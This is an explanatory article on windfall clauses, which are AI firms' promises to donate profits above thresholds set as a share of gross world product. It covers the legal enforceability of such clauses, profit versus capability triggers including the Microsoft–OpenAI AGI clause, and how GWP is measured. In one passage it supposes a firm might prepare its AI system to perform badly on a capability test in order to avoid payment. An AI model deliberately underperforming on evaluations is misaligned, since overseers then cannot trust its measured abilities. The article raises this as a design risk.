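# Windfall clauses for AI firms: triggers set as a share of gross world product

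## What a windfall clause promises

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a firm working on artificial intelligence (AI) to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. The firm signs while such profits are still a remote prospect, and it pays little or nothing unless they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2014. The best-known design comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Under this design, the more a firm earns relative to the output of the world economy, the larger the share of its profit it gives away. No AI firm appears to have signed such a clause.

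The proposal is meant for a future in which AI can do most paid work and a handful of firms own the AI. People could then lose their livelihoods, and donated profits could support them. Shareholders of a few companies could also collect most of the gains, and perhaps the political power that comes with them, so the clause would spread the money more widely. O'Keefe and colleagues also hope the clause would make the transition smoother, because people who know they will share in the proceeds have less reason to press for drastic measures, and because terms are easier to agree on before anyone has become vastly rich. They consider a windfall this large unlikely but not implausible. If AI destroys jobs without making any single firm that rich, the clause raises almost no money.

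### Who owes what to whom

The firm that makes the promise is called the signatory. The discussion mostly concerns private companies, though the 2020 report's definition also covers states, universities and groups of researchers. The body that receives the money is called the distributor. It is the other party to the contract, so it has a legal right to the money, which a public pledge of future generosity would not give it.

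The distributor's form is still undecided. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a grant-making fund whose expert managers would back the projects that did most for human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. They expect the choice to take up a good part of any negotiation with firms.

The payment depends on the firm's profit and the size of the world economy. Profit here means yearly income before income taxes. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' gross domestic product, the value of what each country produces in a year. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe, the lead author, says profits become a windfall once they exceed 1% of GWP. By comparison, Apple, the most profitable technology company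 of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP that year.

The rates are marginal, as in most income taxes, so each applies only to the profit within its bracket. Suppose a clause sets a 20% rate on profit above a threshold, and a firm's annual profit exceeds that threshold by $10 billion. The firm owes $2 billion on the excess, and what it owes on profit below the threshold does not change. In the 2020 design, the marginal rate rises from zero to 1%, then 20%, then 50%.

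A windfall clause is a private contract and leaves governments free to tax the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that if a well-designed global tax ever comes into force, it should replace the clause.

### From a trillion-dollar ceiling to a share of world output

The phrase "windfall clause" was already in use elsewhere. American local governments that subsidise sports arenas sometimes put one in the contract, so that the public gets something back if the owner sells the home team for a large sum. Companies had also given away unexpected profits before. O'Keefe and colleagues recount the case of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, after making those profits, the company worried about criticism and nationalisation and offered the colonial government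 a cheque for social welfare, choosing the amount and timing itself. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that firms promise to share windfall profits before they earn them. *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits him with the first such proposal. He used the idea to illustrate what he calls the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom wanted to show that a commercial firm could follow this principle and still reward its investors. The firm would distribute its profits in the ordinary way up to some very high ceiling, and everything above that would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral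 criterion.

He suggested a ceiling of, for example, a trillion dollars a year, and the passage includes no rule for raising this fixed sum as prices or the world economy grow. He added a parallel rule for states: if one state's GDP exceeded a very high fraction of world GDP, say 90%, the excess would likewise be distributed evenly to everyone. The 2014 proposal therefore already included a relative measure, but only for states.

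Bostrom thought adopting the clause would cost a firm almost nothing, since any one firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. He imagined it starting as a voluntary moral commitment, perhaps followed by law and treaty. He said someone would eventually have to turn the vague formulation into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

The Oxford group took up that job. O'Keefe presented the idea at an Effective Altruism Global conference in June 2019. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper, set out a first version, and O'Keefe and colleagues published the long report in January 2020. The same six people wrote both, and both use the same brackets and rates.

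O'Keefe and colleagues changed Bostrom's threshold to a share of GWP, because a profit that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy. They also made the rates gradual. Bostrom's rule takes 100% of profit above the ceiling, so the firm has no financial reason to earn it. O'Keefe and colleagues required that a signatory always gain from earning more, and their top rate of 50% meets that requirement. Payments also begin well before the windfall threshold, at a token rate of 1% once profit passes 0.1% of GWP.

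The 2019 paper defines a windfall by its cause, as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI, while the 2020 report defines it by size. Both use the same formula, which does not test where the profits came from, so the 2020 definition fits it better. Bostrom's rule for states has no detailed successor. The 2020 report notes only that a signatory other than a for-profit company would need a different unit of measurement.

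O'Keefe and colleagues are unusually reserved about their proposal. They offer the schedule of rates as an illustration and a "proof of concept", and say that an ideal one might differ greatly. In the earlier paper they concede that taxation might be preferable overall. In the long report they write of the clause that they are "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". They think it is promising enough to investigate, and they expect public debate about it to be useful even if it turns out that the clause should not be adopted.

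### When the promise starts to bind

A signatory is bound from the day it signs but owes money only in years when its profit is high enough. The long gap between signing and payment creates most of the legal difficulty.

American law does not normally enforce a bare promise to make a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues see two ways around this. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the signatory's philanthropy, the clause is an ordinary contract. If the distributor gives nothing back, the firm may still have to pay under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that makes promises binding when others could reasonably be expected to rely on them. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats charitable pledges as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. California and New York still require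 some actual reliance, which O'Keefe and colleagues think the work of setting up a distributor would supply. The token payments also help, because a firm that has paid small sums for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

A signatory's own shareholders may also object. Directors must act in the company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars looks hard to square with that duty. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of a large share of big American companies, allow "reasonable" corporate donations. They take guidance from the federal tax deduction for charitable gifts, which is capped at 10% of a company's taxable income. A windfall payment could well exceed that limit.

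The authors answer that a court should judge the decision as of the day of signing, when a windfall was improbable and the expected cost was small. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would be an absurd amount to pay someone to run a $100 million company, but nobody could have counted on such a gain in 2005.

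A shareholder who wanted to challenge the clause in court would normally have about three years from the signing to sue, and later payments under the contract would not restart that period. The deadline would probably pass long before a windfall arrived.

This reasoning works only for a firm that signs early. Once a company can see a windfall coming, the expected cost is no longer small, so its directors have a weaker legal defense for signing and stronger reasons to refuse. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues call the clause an *ex ante* commitment, meaning one already in force before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits, and their 2020 report describes the project as time-sensitive.

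It is uncertain how far a court would follow the authors' reasoning. They admit that judges might depart from precedent for a contract this novel, and that a firm earning more than 1% of gross world product would be one of the most powerful agents in the world, with the means to fight enforcement or corrupt it. Their suggested safeguards include making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. These safeguards would help if both parties accepted the court's authority, but they would be much less effective against a firm that rejected it.

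Drafting also varies by country. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a follow-up on English law, recommends stating the agreement's purpose in its opening recitals and adding express duties of good faith, so that a court can more easily find against a firm that deliberately frustrates the clause.

### Who has signed

Since the clause is voluntary, firms need a reason to sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing would win public goodwill, help recruit researchers who care about such commitments, and lower the risk that governments later tax or expropriate the firm. The firm would start to gain goodwill at once but would pay much later, if ever.

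So far this has not been enough. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, set a deadline of 2025. Its 121 forecasters put the chance at 1% by the end, and it resolved "No" in February 2025. News coverage and web searches turn up no signatory between then and late 2026. That is weaker evidence than the Metaculus result, because a small firm could sign without attracting any press, and a clause could sit unnoticed in a company's legal filings. The English-law analysis also advises signatories against loud publicity because it might breach competition law. But a secret clause would earn none of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile, so a secret signatory among the large firms seems unlikely. OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report, but there is no sign that it signed.

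Among other promises by AI companies, the closest to a windfall clause is in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026). Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Like a windfall clause, this commitment can grow with the firm's success. But the increases depend on the company's value, not on its profit or GWP, and are at the board's discretion. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, so no independent distributor has a right to be paid.

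*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled how its plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI's main proposal, from April 2026, is a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. It is a public policy proposal and does not commit OpenAI to give up any particular share of its profits. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the reporters that Anthropic's announcement was more a statement of future intent than a step taken now. A windfall clause also concerns the future, but it would fix the formula and the recipient's rights when signed.

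## Why the trigger is profit and not capability

A formula fixed at signing has to refer to something that both parties will still recognise decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the signatory's yearly profit. They could instead have chosen a capability trigger, which would start the obligation when an AI system can do certain things, whatever the firm earns. The obvious candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people.

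Their 2020 report contains no argument against a capability trigger. They list six ways to vary the formula, including payment in shares and a trigger based on market value, and none depends on what an AI system can do. The reasons below come from the criteria they set for the formula and from O'Keefe's public remarks. Some are explicit in those sources, and others are inferences.

### What the designers say

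The clearest reason O'Keefe and colleagues give is that they are mainly concerned about extreme concentration of the wealth that AI generates. A firm's profit as a share of the world's income measures fairly directly how much of that income its owners collect, while capability would only help to predict it.

Profit is only a rough guide to which people end up rich. The authors concede that the clause is an imperfect tool for reaching wealthy shareholders, because some shareholders are not wealthy. A firm owned mostly by pension funds would owe as much as an equally profitable firm owned by its founder. They also distinguish their concern from the usual complaint about monopoly, which is that high prices stop some people from buying and move money from customers to owners. The clause does nothing about the lost sales, but it partly makes up for the transfer.

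They also want a wide range of outsiders to be able to check what the signatory owes and whether it has paid. The firm's financial statements supply the profit figure, and a designated body such as the World Bank supplies GWP. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe says the team considered several designs and settled on one that resembles an income tax, partly because people other than the signatories needed to understand it.

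Contract law is another reason to base the trigger on profit. Courts generally enforce a contract only if its essential terms are reasonably definite, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that unambiguous terms are more likely to be enforced.

None of these passages compares profit with AGI as a trigger, but their endnotes illustrate the problem with using AGI. They quote a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers saw a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance that it would automate all human jobs within 120 years. The two conditions sound similar, but by the researchers' estimates, choosing one instead of the other as the trigger would move the payment date by 75 years.

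The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because a contract can refer a vague question to a named referee. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be very hard to define in advance which future taxes should replace the clause, so they propose that an independent body decide when the time comes. A panel could similarly rule on whether AGI has been achieved. That would probably satisfy a court, though the parties would then fight over who sat on the panel and what evidence it saw.

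O'Keefe admits in the Future of Life Institute interview that tracking profit "is not as straight forward as it seems", since firms can spend or reallocate their money. He was already leaning towards a trigger based on market value. Two parties can usually agree on what profit a firm reported, but they may still disagree about whether the firm arranged its affairs to report less.

O'Keefe also argues that nobody knows what the economics of AGI will look like, so the mechanism has to work despite that uncertainty. A payment tied to profit does not require anyone to predict what form advanced AI will take. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that many separate AI services might do the work, with no single general system among them. A clause about "a system" that outperforms people might then never apply, even if one firm owned all the services and grew enormously rich.

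### What their criteria imply

A capability condition is either met or not, so it doesn't determine how much a firm owes. The simplest fix is a fixed sum, due when a system passes some test. But this would break another of the authors' criteria, because the authors warn that a firm approaching a jump in its total obligations has a clear motive to act strategically. It might delay the test or prepare the system to do badly on it. Profit rises gradually, so a payment based on profit can too. A capability trigger could also have steps, with a larger payment at each level, but the parties would then have to agree on several definitions, when agreeing on one was already hard.

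Ability to pay is another reason to tie the trigger to profit. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this idea without using the phrase. They say that scaling obligations with profit means only very successful firms will owe much, and they do not want payments to cut a signatory's investment to unacceptable levels. A firm can reach a capability milestone with no income, and if money fell due then, it would have to borrow or sell shares to pay. Its directors would also find such a promise harder to defend to shareholders, since their legal defense depends on the low expected cost of signing.

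The profit trigger is in one sense a capability test, though a very indirect one. In his 2019 conference talk, O'Keefe uses both of the group's definitions of a windfall: a gain that requires a fundamental breakthrough, something like AGI, and profit above 1% of GWP. The assumption seems to be that no firm would earn that much without such a breakthrough. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had earned that much, which gives the assumption some support. But a breakthrough might not produce that much profit, and a firm might reach the threshold without one.

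### The $100 billion definition of AGI

For years, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI included a condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Their 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

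Applying that definition requires judgment, because it is unclear how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly" autonomous, whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether the work includes physical labour. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that companies need something more concrete when they sign an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived.

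The companies seem to have reached the same view by 2023. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In Willison's account of the report, the agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, also based on The Information's reporting, describes a hybrid definition under which the systems had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors.

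The $100 billion was the total that a group of investors could collect, not a yearly amount or OpenAI's own income. People often shorten this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which is misleading. OpenAI capped those investors' returns at the time, and O'Keefe and colleagues give the cap for the first round as one hundred times the original investment.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to earn the money. The wording that Willison quotes requires only the ability to generate it, so OpenAI could in principle have met the condition before making the sales. Someone would then have had to forecast what a system could earn, which is much harder than reading a profit figure in a company's accounts. The Decoder describes systems that "need to generate" the returns, which sounds more like a requirement to earn the money. Both reports are second-hand, and neither settles the question.

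On either reading, $100 billion is far below the windfall threshold, which is a profit of 1% of GWP in a single year. GWP in 2018 was about $85.8 trillion by the World Bank figure that O'Keefe and colleagues use, so the threshold was about $858 billion. If OpenAI had earned $100 billion evenly over ten years, its yearly profit would have been about 0.01% of 2018 GWP, and it would have owed nothing under the 2020 schedule. If it had earned the whole sum in one year, it would have just passed the 0.1% mark and owed about $142 million. The world economy has grown since 2018, so $100 billion is now even further below the threshold.

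OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so a profit condition would have protected Microsoft against an early declaration. Under a windfall clause with a capability trigger, the signatory would instead want to deny that it had AGI, and it would hold most of the evidence. Microsoft at least had the money to contest OpenAI's judgment, whereas a newly formed distributor would have to prove from outside that the signatory had AGI.

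The companies kept revising the arrangement. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and runs through 2032, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

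Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and so do analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). They are probably right about the main commercial terms, which now depend on calendar dates. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention the clause by name or cover Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. Under the October 2025 terms, those rights would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so the AGI condition could survive there.

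This is only one contract, and the companies had commercial reasons for each change. OpenAI cites simplicity and predictability as the aims of the latest change. Still, two companies with strong incentives to draft the contract well started with a capability definition, added a sum of money, then added a panel, and finally used dates for the terms that mattered most. That history supports the Oxford group's choice of a trigger that people can look up. It also shows that a money figure helps much less if it refers to profits that a system might earn.

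### What a profit trigger misses

The main drawback of waiting for profit is the delay, since a firm's AI can become capable years before the firm makes money. OpenAI was operating at a loss in late 2024 and, according to The Decoder, did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. In the meantime, employers could already be replacing staff with AI that its developer sells below cost. A firm can also prolong the delay by reinvesting its earnings. O’Keefe and colleagues leave this delay out of their worked example, which they offer only as a simple illustration. They place a $5 trillion profit in 2060, roughly the year by which surveyed experts expected AI to outperform humans at all economically relevant tasks.

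Delay may also make the promise harder to enforce. A firm that still depends on outside investors has strong reasons to respect a court, but those reasons weaken as it grows more powerful. A capability trigger could impose duties earlier. The token payments are meant to build the habit of paying before the stakes are high, but they also depend on profit, so a loss-making firm would not make them.

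Some powerful AI systems might make no profit. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe accepts that the clause might never apply if a government, university or non-profit organisation built the decisive AI, or if many firms shared the gains and none earned enough by itself to trigger the clause. He suggests that a modified clause could cover some of these cases.

If a developer gives its system away, the benefits go to the users, so there is less need for a clause meant to spread concentrated wealth. It is not obvious that a developer that owed nothing in that situation would have escaped a duty, although the release might be dangerous for other reasons. The clause's failure to cover a state that kept such a system for its own use is more troubling, and Bostrom's separate rule for states was meant to address it in part.

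Money could also stop being a good measure of benefit. A questioner at the 2019 talk asked when the project might be pointless, and O'Keefe replied that money might matter little in an economy without scarcity. Shareholders would still want something from the company, perhaps vouchers for its services, and O'Keefe thought the clause could capture such benefits. The formula published the following year counts only income, so it would need rewriting to include them. O'Keefe considered another failure more likely, in which firms start to serve their insiders, shareholders lose the power to stop them, and the gains stay inside the company.

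### What it catches by mistake

The formula does not test where profit comes from, so a signatory could owe money even if none of its profit came from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues identify one existing firm that earned enough in 2018 to owe anything, the oil company Saudi Aramco. Its profit of about $111 billion was 0.129% of GWP. If Aramco had signed, it would have owed 1% of the part above $85.8 billion, or about $250 million.

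A technology company that signs a windfall clause could pass the first threshold on profits that don't come from AI. Apple earned about $59.5 billion in 2018, and another $27 billion from selling phones would have taken it past that threshold.

If a clause counted only profit from AI, it would bring back the kind of dispute that a profit trigger is meant to avoid. Suppose a phone sells partly because AI improves its photographs, or an advertising company uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. Someone would have to decide how much of the profit came from AI, and the firm would have an incentive to underestimate it. Counting all of the firm's profit is cruder but much easier to check.

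The mistake also costs fairly little at the bottom of the scale, where the rate is 1%. It would become expensive only above the windfall threshold, which no firm had reached as of 2020, through AI or otherwise. The design therefore relies on the choice of signatories to keep the clause focused on AI. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "firm" as an entity that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI systems capable of generating windfall profits.

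### Three firms under both triggers

A laboratory whose system can do most office work, but which sells access at a loss, owes nothing under a profit trigger. Under a capability trigger it owes whatever the contract specifies. If that is a fixed sum of, say, $10 billion, the money would have to come from lenders or new investors, who might refuse to provide it. If it is a share of profit once the firm has AGI, the payment is again zero. A capability trigger produces something here only if the firm can give what it already has, such as its own shares. Owing nothing under the profit trigger is defensible if the aim is to collect from firms that have become rich from sales, since this firm charges customers less than the service costs, but it does not help the office workers who have lost their jobs.

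Suppose a chip maker with no frontier model of its own earns $1 trillion in a year by selling processors to AI developers. With gross world product at its 2018 level, the 2020 schedule would require it to pay about $36 billion. A capability trigger tied to the firm's own systems would require nothing, however much its shareholders gained from AI. Profit is the better trigger here because the clause is about concentrated wealth.

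That assumes the chip maker has signed. It might not count as a "firm" under the 2020 definition unless its own use of AI qualified it, and a campaign aimed at the developers of famous models could easily miss it. If only those developers signed and most of the profit went to their suppliers, neither trigger would help.

The hardest case for the designers is a firm that automates its own research and sells very little. It could have the most capable systems in the world and still lose money. A capability trigger would in principle cover this firm, but the evidence would be inside the company. Outsiders could not run their own tests without a product on the market, and an expert panel would see only what the firm chose to show it unless the contract included inspection rights. A profit trigger would take effect later if the firm began to sell what its research had produced, but might never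 do so if the people in charge preferred to keep the systems and their advantages for themselves.

Inspection, access to the systems or some influence over their use would probably matter more to the public at that stage than a payment from such a firm. A firm can provide those things without any income, so a capability trigger suits them better than it suits a donation. For example, the AGI condition between Microsoft and OpenAI changed who held certain rights to the technology and did not require a payment to charity.

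### Benefits and control

The 2020 design distributes profits from AI "but does not distribute control of it", as O'Keefe and colleagues put it. They largely grant the objection that this leaves advanced AI in private hands, and say they have mostly avoided the question of who ought to control it. They sympathize with the view that everyone should have a say in how such a powerful tool is used, but neither endorse it nor examine it closely. Even in the version where the distributor receives shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes.

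O'Keefe took the same position in the 2019 talk, saying that a body representing humanity might reasonably control AGI and that the project did not address this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says the project has no good solution to private control, other than buying shares in the company with donated money or having the firm commit shares in the first place. He adds that private developers seemed to him to be behaving fairly responsibly overall, and that he did not know what the ideal ownership of AI would be.

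A profit trigger misses a firm that holds great power but earns nothing. That is a serious problem, but it counts less against the trigger because it is mainly a problem of control, which the designers had set aside before they wrote the formula. Control and the distribution of wealth are not fully separate, though. O'Keefe and colleagues want to spread wealth partly because concentrated wealth brings political power, and they say that large payments would mildly reduce a successful firm's ability to resist the law. If power can arrive years before profit, the clause cannot reduce it until then.

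They argue that decisions about who benefits from the donated money need to be legitimate and accountable, and should not rest with private parties alone. They do not address decisions about what the AI itself does, which they leave to other work.

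## Gross world product as the yardstick

A clause tied to profit must define how much profit counts as a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold relative to gross world product (GWP) so that it keeps its meaning as the economy grows, a requirement they call scale-sensitivity ("elasticity" in their shorter 2019 paper). This requirement is more pressing for AI because the breakthroughs that could give one firm a windfall could also make the whole economy grow faster than usual.

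### A fixed threshold in a growing economy

World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, so thresholds of $1 trillion and 1% of GWP would have been close that year. The table shows how the gap between them would widen at two steady growth rates, ignoring inflation.

| Years after 2025 | 1% of GWP, 3% growth | $1 trillion as a share of GWP, 3% growth | 1% of GWP, 20% growth | $1 trillion as a share of GWP, 20% growth |
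|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.18 trillion | 0.84% | $1.18 trillion | 0.84% |
| 10 | $1.59 trillion | 0.63% | $7.33 trillion | 0.14% |
| 20 | $2.14 trillion | 0.47% | $45.4 trillion | 0.02% |
| 30 | $2.87 trillion | 0.35% | $281 trillion | 0.004% |

The lower rate is close to the current rate of world growth. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The world economy has not grown at the higher rate in recent years. The fastest growth since 2018 in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) was 6.7% in 2021, when output rebounded from the pandemic.

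At 3% growth, the fixed $1 trillion threshold would take about 72 years to shrink to 0.1% of GWP, the point where the 2020 schedule begins to charge its token 1%. At 20% growth, it would take less than 12 years. The fixed clause would then charge windfall rates to firms no larger, relative to the world economy, than Saudi Aramco was in 2018.

Inflation also reduces the real value of a fixed sum. In the IMF's April 2026 projections, which include price changes, world output rises from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, or about 5% a year. The parties could raise a fixed threshold in line with prices, but that would not correct for real growth.

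A drawback of a relative threshold is that very large profits can fall below it when the economy is very large. If the world economy grew 20% a year for 20 years, a firm could earn $40 trillion a year and still be below the windfall threshold. That is more than the entire 2026 output of the United States, which is $32.6 trillion according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on IMF forecasts. The firm would owe about $355 billion, less than 1% of its profit.

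Whether that is a flaw depends on what the money is for. If the worry is that one firm's owners will collect an outsized share of the world's income, the firm in this example is not yet a great concern. If the aim is to support people who have lost their jobs, the low payment is harder to defend, because their living costs don't depend on the firm's size relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues also want payments to be large enough for the problems they address, and here that criterion conflicts with scale-sensitivity. However, governments in such a rich world would have far more to spend on the same problems.

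The worked example in the 2020 report shows how much the payment depends on the size of the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues use estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that put GWP in 2060 at $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A firm with $5 trillion in profit would owe about $488 billion. They note that advanced AI could make GWP higher than forecast. If it were twice as high, the same profit would fall just below the windfall threshold, and the firm would owe about $45 billion.

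### The thresholds in current dollars

The World Bank puts gross world product for 2025 at $118.35 trillion, a figure the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in its FRED series *Gross Domestic Product for World*. The IMF's April figure for the same year is $118.18 trillion. Choosing one figure over the other would change the windfall threshold by less than $2 billion. Only forecasts are available for 2026, and the IMF raised its forecast from $126.3 trillion in April to more than $128 trillion in October.

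All these figures convert national output into dollars at market exchange rates. The alternative is purchasing power parity (PPP), which uses the rates at which the same goods would cost the same in every country. Rent, haircuts and many other things are cheaper in poorer countries, so those countries' output is worth more at PPP and the world total is much larger.

| GWP figure | GWP | 0.1% | 1% (windfall threshold) | 10% |
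|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, market rates (FRED, from the World Bank) | $118.4 trillion | $118 billion | $1.18 trillion | $11.8 trillion |
| 2026 forecast, market rates (Voronoi, from the IMF) | $128 trillion | $128 billion | $1.28 trillion | $12.8 trillion |
| 2025, PPP (IMF) | $210.3 trillion | $210 billion | $2.10 trillion | $21.0 trillion |
| 2026 forecast, PPP (IMF) | $222.8 trillion | $223 billion | $2.23 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

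Measuring GWP at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of market exchange rates raises every threshold for 2025 by 78%. A firm that earned $1.5 trillion that year would owe about $74 billion at market rates and about $13 billion at PPP. The rule in the 2020 report defines GWP only as global GDP, although the accompanying 2018 comparisons use market rates. A contract that copied the rule word for word would therefore leave the choice between market rates and PPP open to dispute, with tens of billions of dollars at stake.

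Market exchange rates suit this purpose better than purchasing power parity (PPP) rates. A firm's accounts convert its foreign earnings into dollars at market rates, so dividing that profit by a PPP total would compare two different kinds of dollar. PPP is closer to what people can buy and less exposed to currency movements, but PPP rates are estimates, and the IMF has revised the weights it builds from them several times since the 1990s. A signatory would also have a reason to argue for PPP, because it would nearly double the firm's thresholds.

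### Lags, revisions and currency swings

O'Keefe and colleagues think the parties can remove enough ambiguity to make costly disputes unlikely if the World Bank or a similar body supplies the GWP figure. The main difficulty is that no official figure is final when the firm closes its books. On December 17, 2025, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series still ended with 2024. The 2025 figure was available by the end of June 2026, months after a firm with a December year-end would normally know its profit.

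The figures then keep changing. Between those two releases the World Bank's estimate for 2024 rose from $110.98 trillion to $111.67 trillion, or 0.6%, and its estimates for 2021, 2022 and 2023 each rose by more than $600 billion. Estimates for older years change too, as with the IMF's figure for 2018, which is $85.9 trillion in an April 2021 edition of its data, in DBnomics' *World*, and $87.2 trillion in the April 2026 edition.

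For a firm with profits between 1% and 10% of GWP, each additional $1 trillion of GWP cuts the payment by about $1.9 billion. The windfall threshold rises by $10 billion, which moves $10 billion of profit from the 20% rate to the 1% rate, and another $1 billion moves from the 1% rate to zero. The revision to 2024 would have been worth about $1.3 billion to such a firm, a small part of a trillion-dollar profit but more than enough to pay for a lawsuit.

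Some revisions come from changes in what statisticians count. Nigeria recently updated its national accounts to include previously unrecorded activity, such as parts of the digital economy and of informal farming, which raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8%, according to the notes to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The IMF also must choose among exchange rates for Iran, and it has left Syria out since 2011 for lack of adequate data. These countries are too small to move GWP very far, but a comparable change in the United States or China would.

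Currency swings can change GWP more than ordinary revisions do. In the DBnomics series, GWP fell from $79.2 trillion in 2014 to $74.9 trillion in 2015, mostly because the dollar rose against other currencies. StatisticsTimes' *World GDP* counts seven years in which the dollar total fell, but only two, 2009 and 2020, in which real output did. The 2015 fall lowered the windfall threshold by about $42 billion, so a firm already above it would have owed about $8 billion more on the same dollar profit. A signatory with large foreign sales would have been partly protected, because its foreign earnings would also have shrunk in dollars, but one that sold mainly to Americans would have had almost no protection.

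A few contract terms would settle most of this:

- The contract names one exact series, such as the World Bank's GDP in current US dollars, and a substitute in case the World Bank stops publishing it.
- The firm makes a provisional payment soon after its year ends, using the latest published GWP, and corrects it with interest once the World Bank publishes the figure for that year.
- The parties allow one further correction, perhaps two years later, and then treat the year as closed.
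- If the firm's financial year straddles two calendar years, the contract blends the two GWP figures by the number of months in each.

Forecasts are a poor substitute for published figures. In October 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion, over $4 trillion below the forecast made a year later. The forecasts also depend on assumed exchange rates. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) holds most real exchange rates constant at their average from July 31 to August 28.

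The parties could also smooth out currency swings by averaging GWP over three years. At 3% growth, the average of the latest three years is about 3% below the current figure, which hardly matters. At 20% growth, it is about 16% below, so the threshold would lag well behind the economy in just the conditions that led the designers to choose GWP. A firm worried about the dollar would do better to hedge in the currency markets than to change the formula.

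### Why the ratio is not a true share

Profit and GWP measure different things, so a proportional profit of 1% does not mean that one firm receives 1% of everything the world produces. GWP is the sum of value added, which is what producers sell minus what they buy from other producers, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. Wages come out of value added, and so does the wear on equipment, which the World Bank does not deduct when it calculates GDP.

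A hypothetical firm sells $3 trillion of AI services and spends $1 trillion on electricity and other supplies, so its value added is $2 trillion. It pays $500 billion in wages and writes off $300 billion of ageing equipment, which leaves a profit of $1.2 trillion if it has no other income or costs. The firm produces about 1.7% of GWP at the 2025 level, but its profit is equal to about 1.0% of GWP.

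Profit can also include gains that GWP leaves out. Suppose the same firm owns part of another AI company, and the value of that stake rises by $300 billion. If accounting rules require the firm to record the increase as income, its pre-tax profit becomes $1.5 trillion and it owes another $60 billion. Nobody has produced anything more, so GWP does not change, and the firm has received no cash to pay with. Selling a building or a subsidiary for more than its book value also raises profit without raising GWP, but the firm does receive cash. In principle, such gains could push profit above 100% of GWP, where the top bracket in the 2020 schedule ends.

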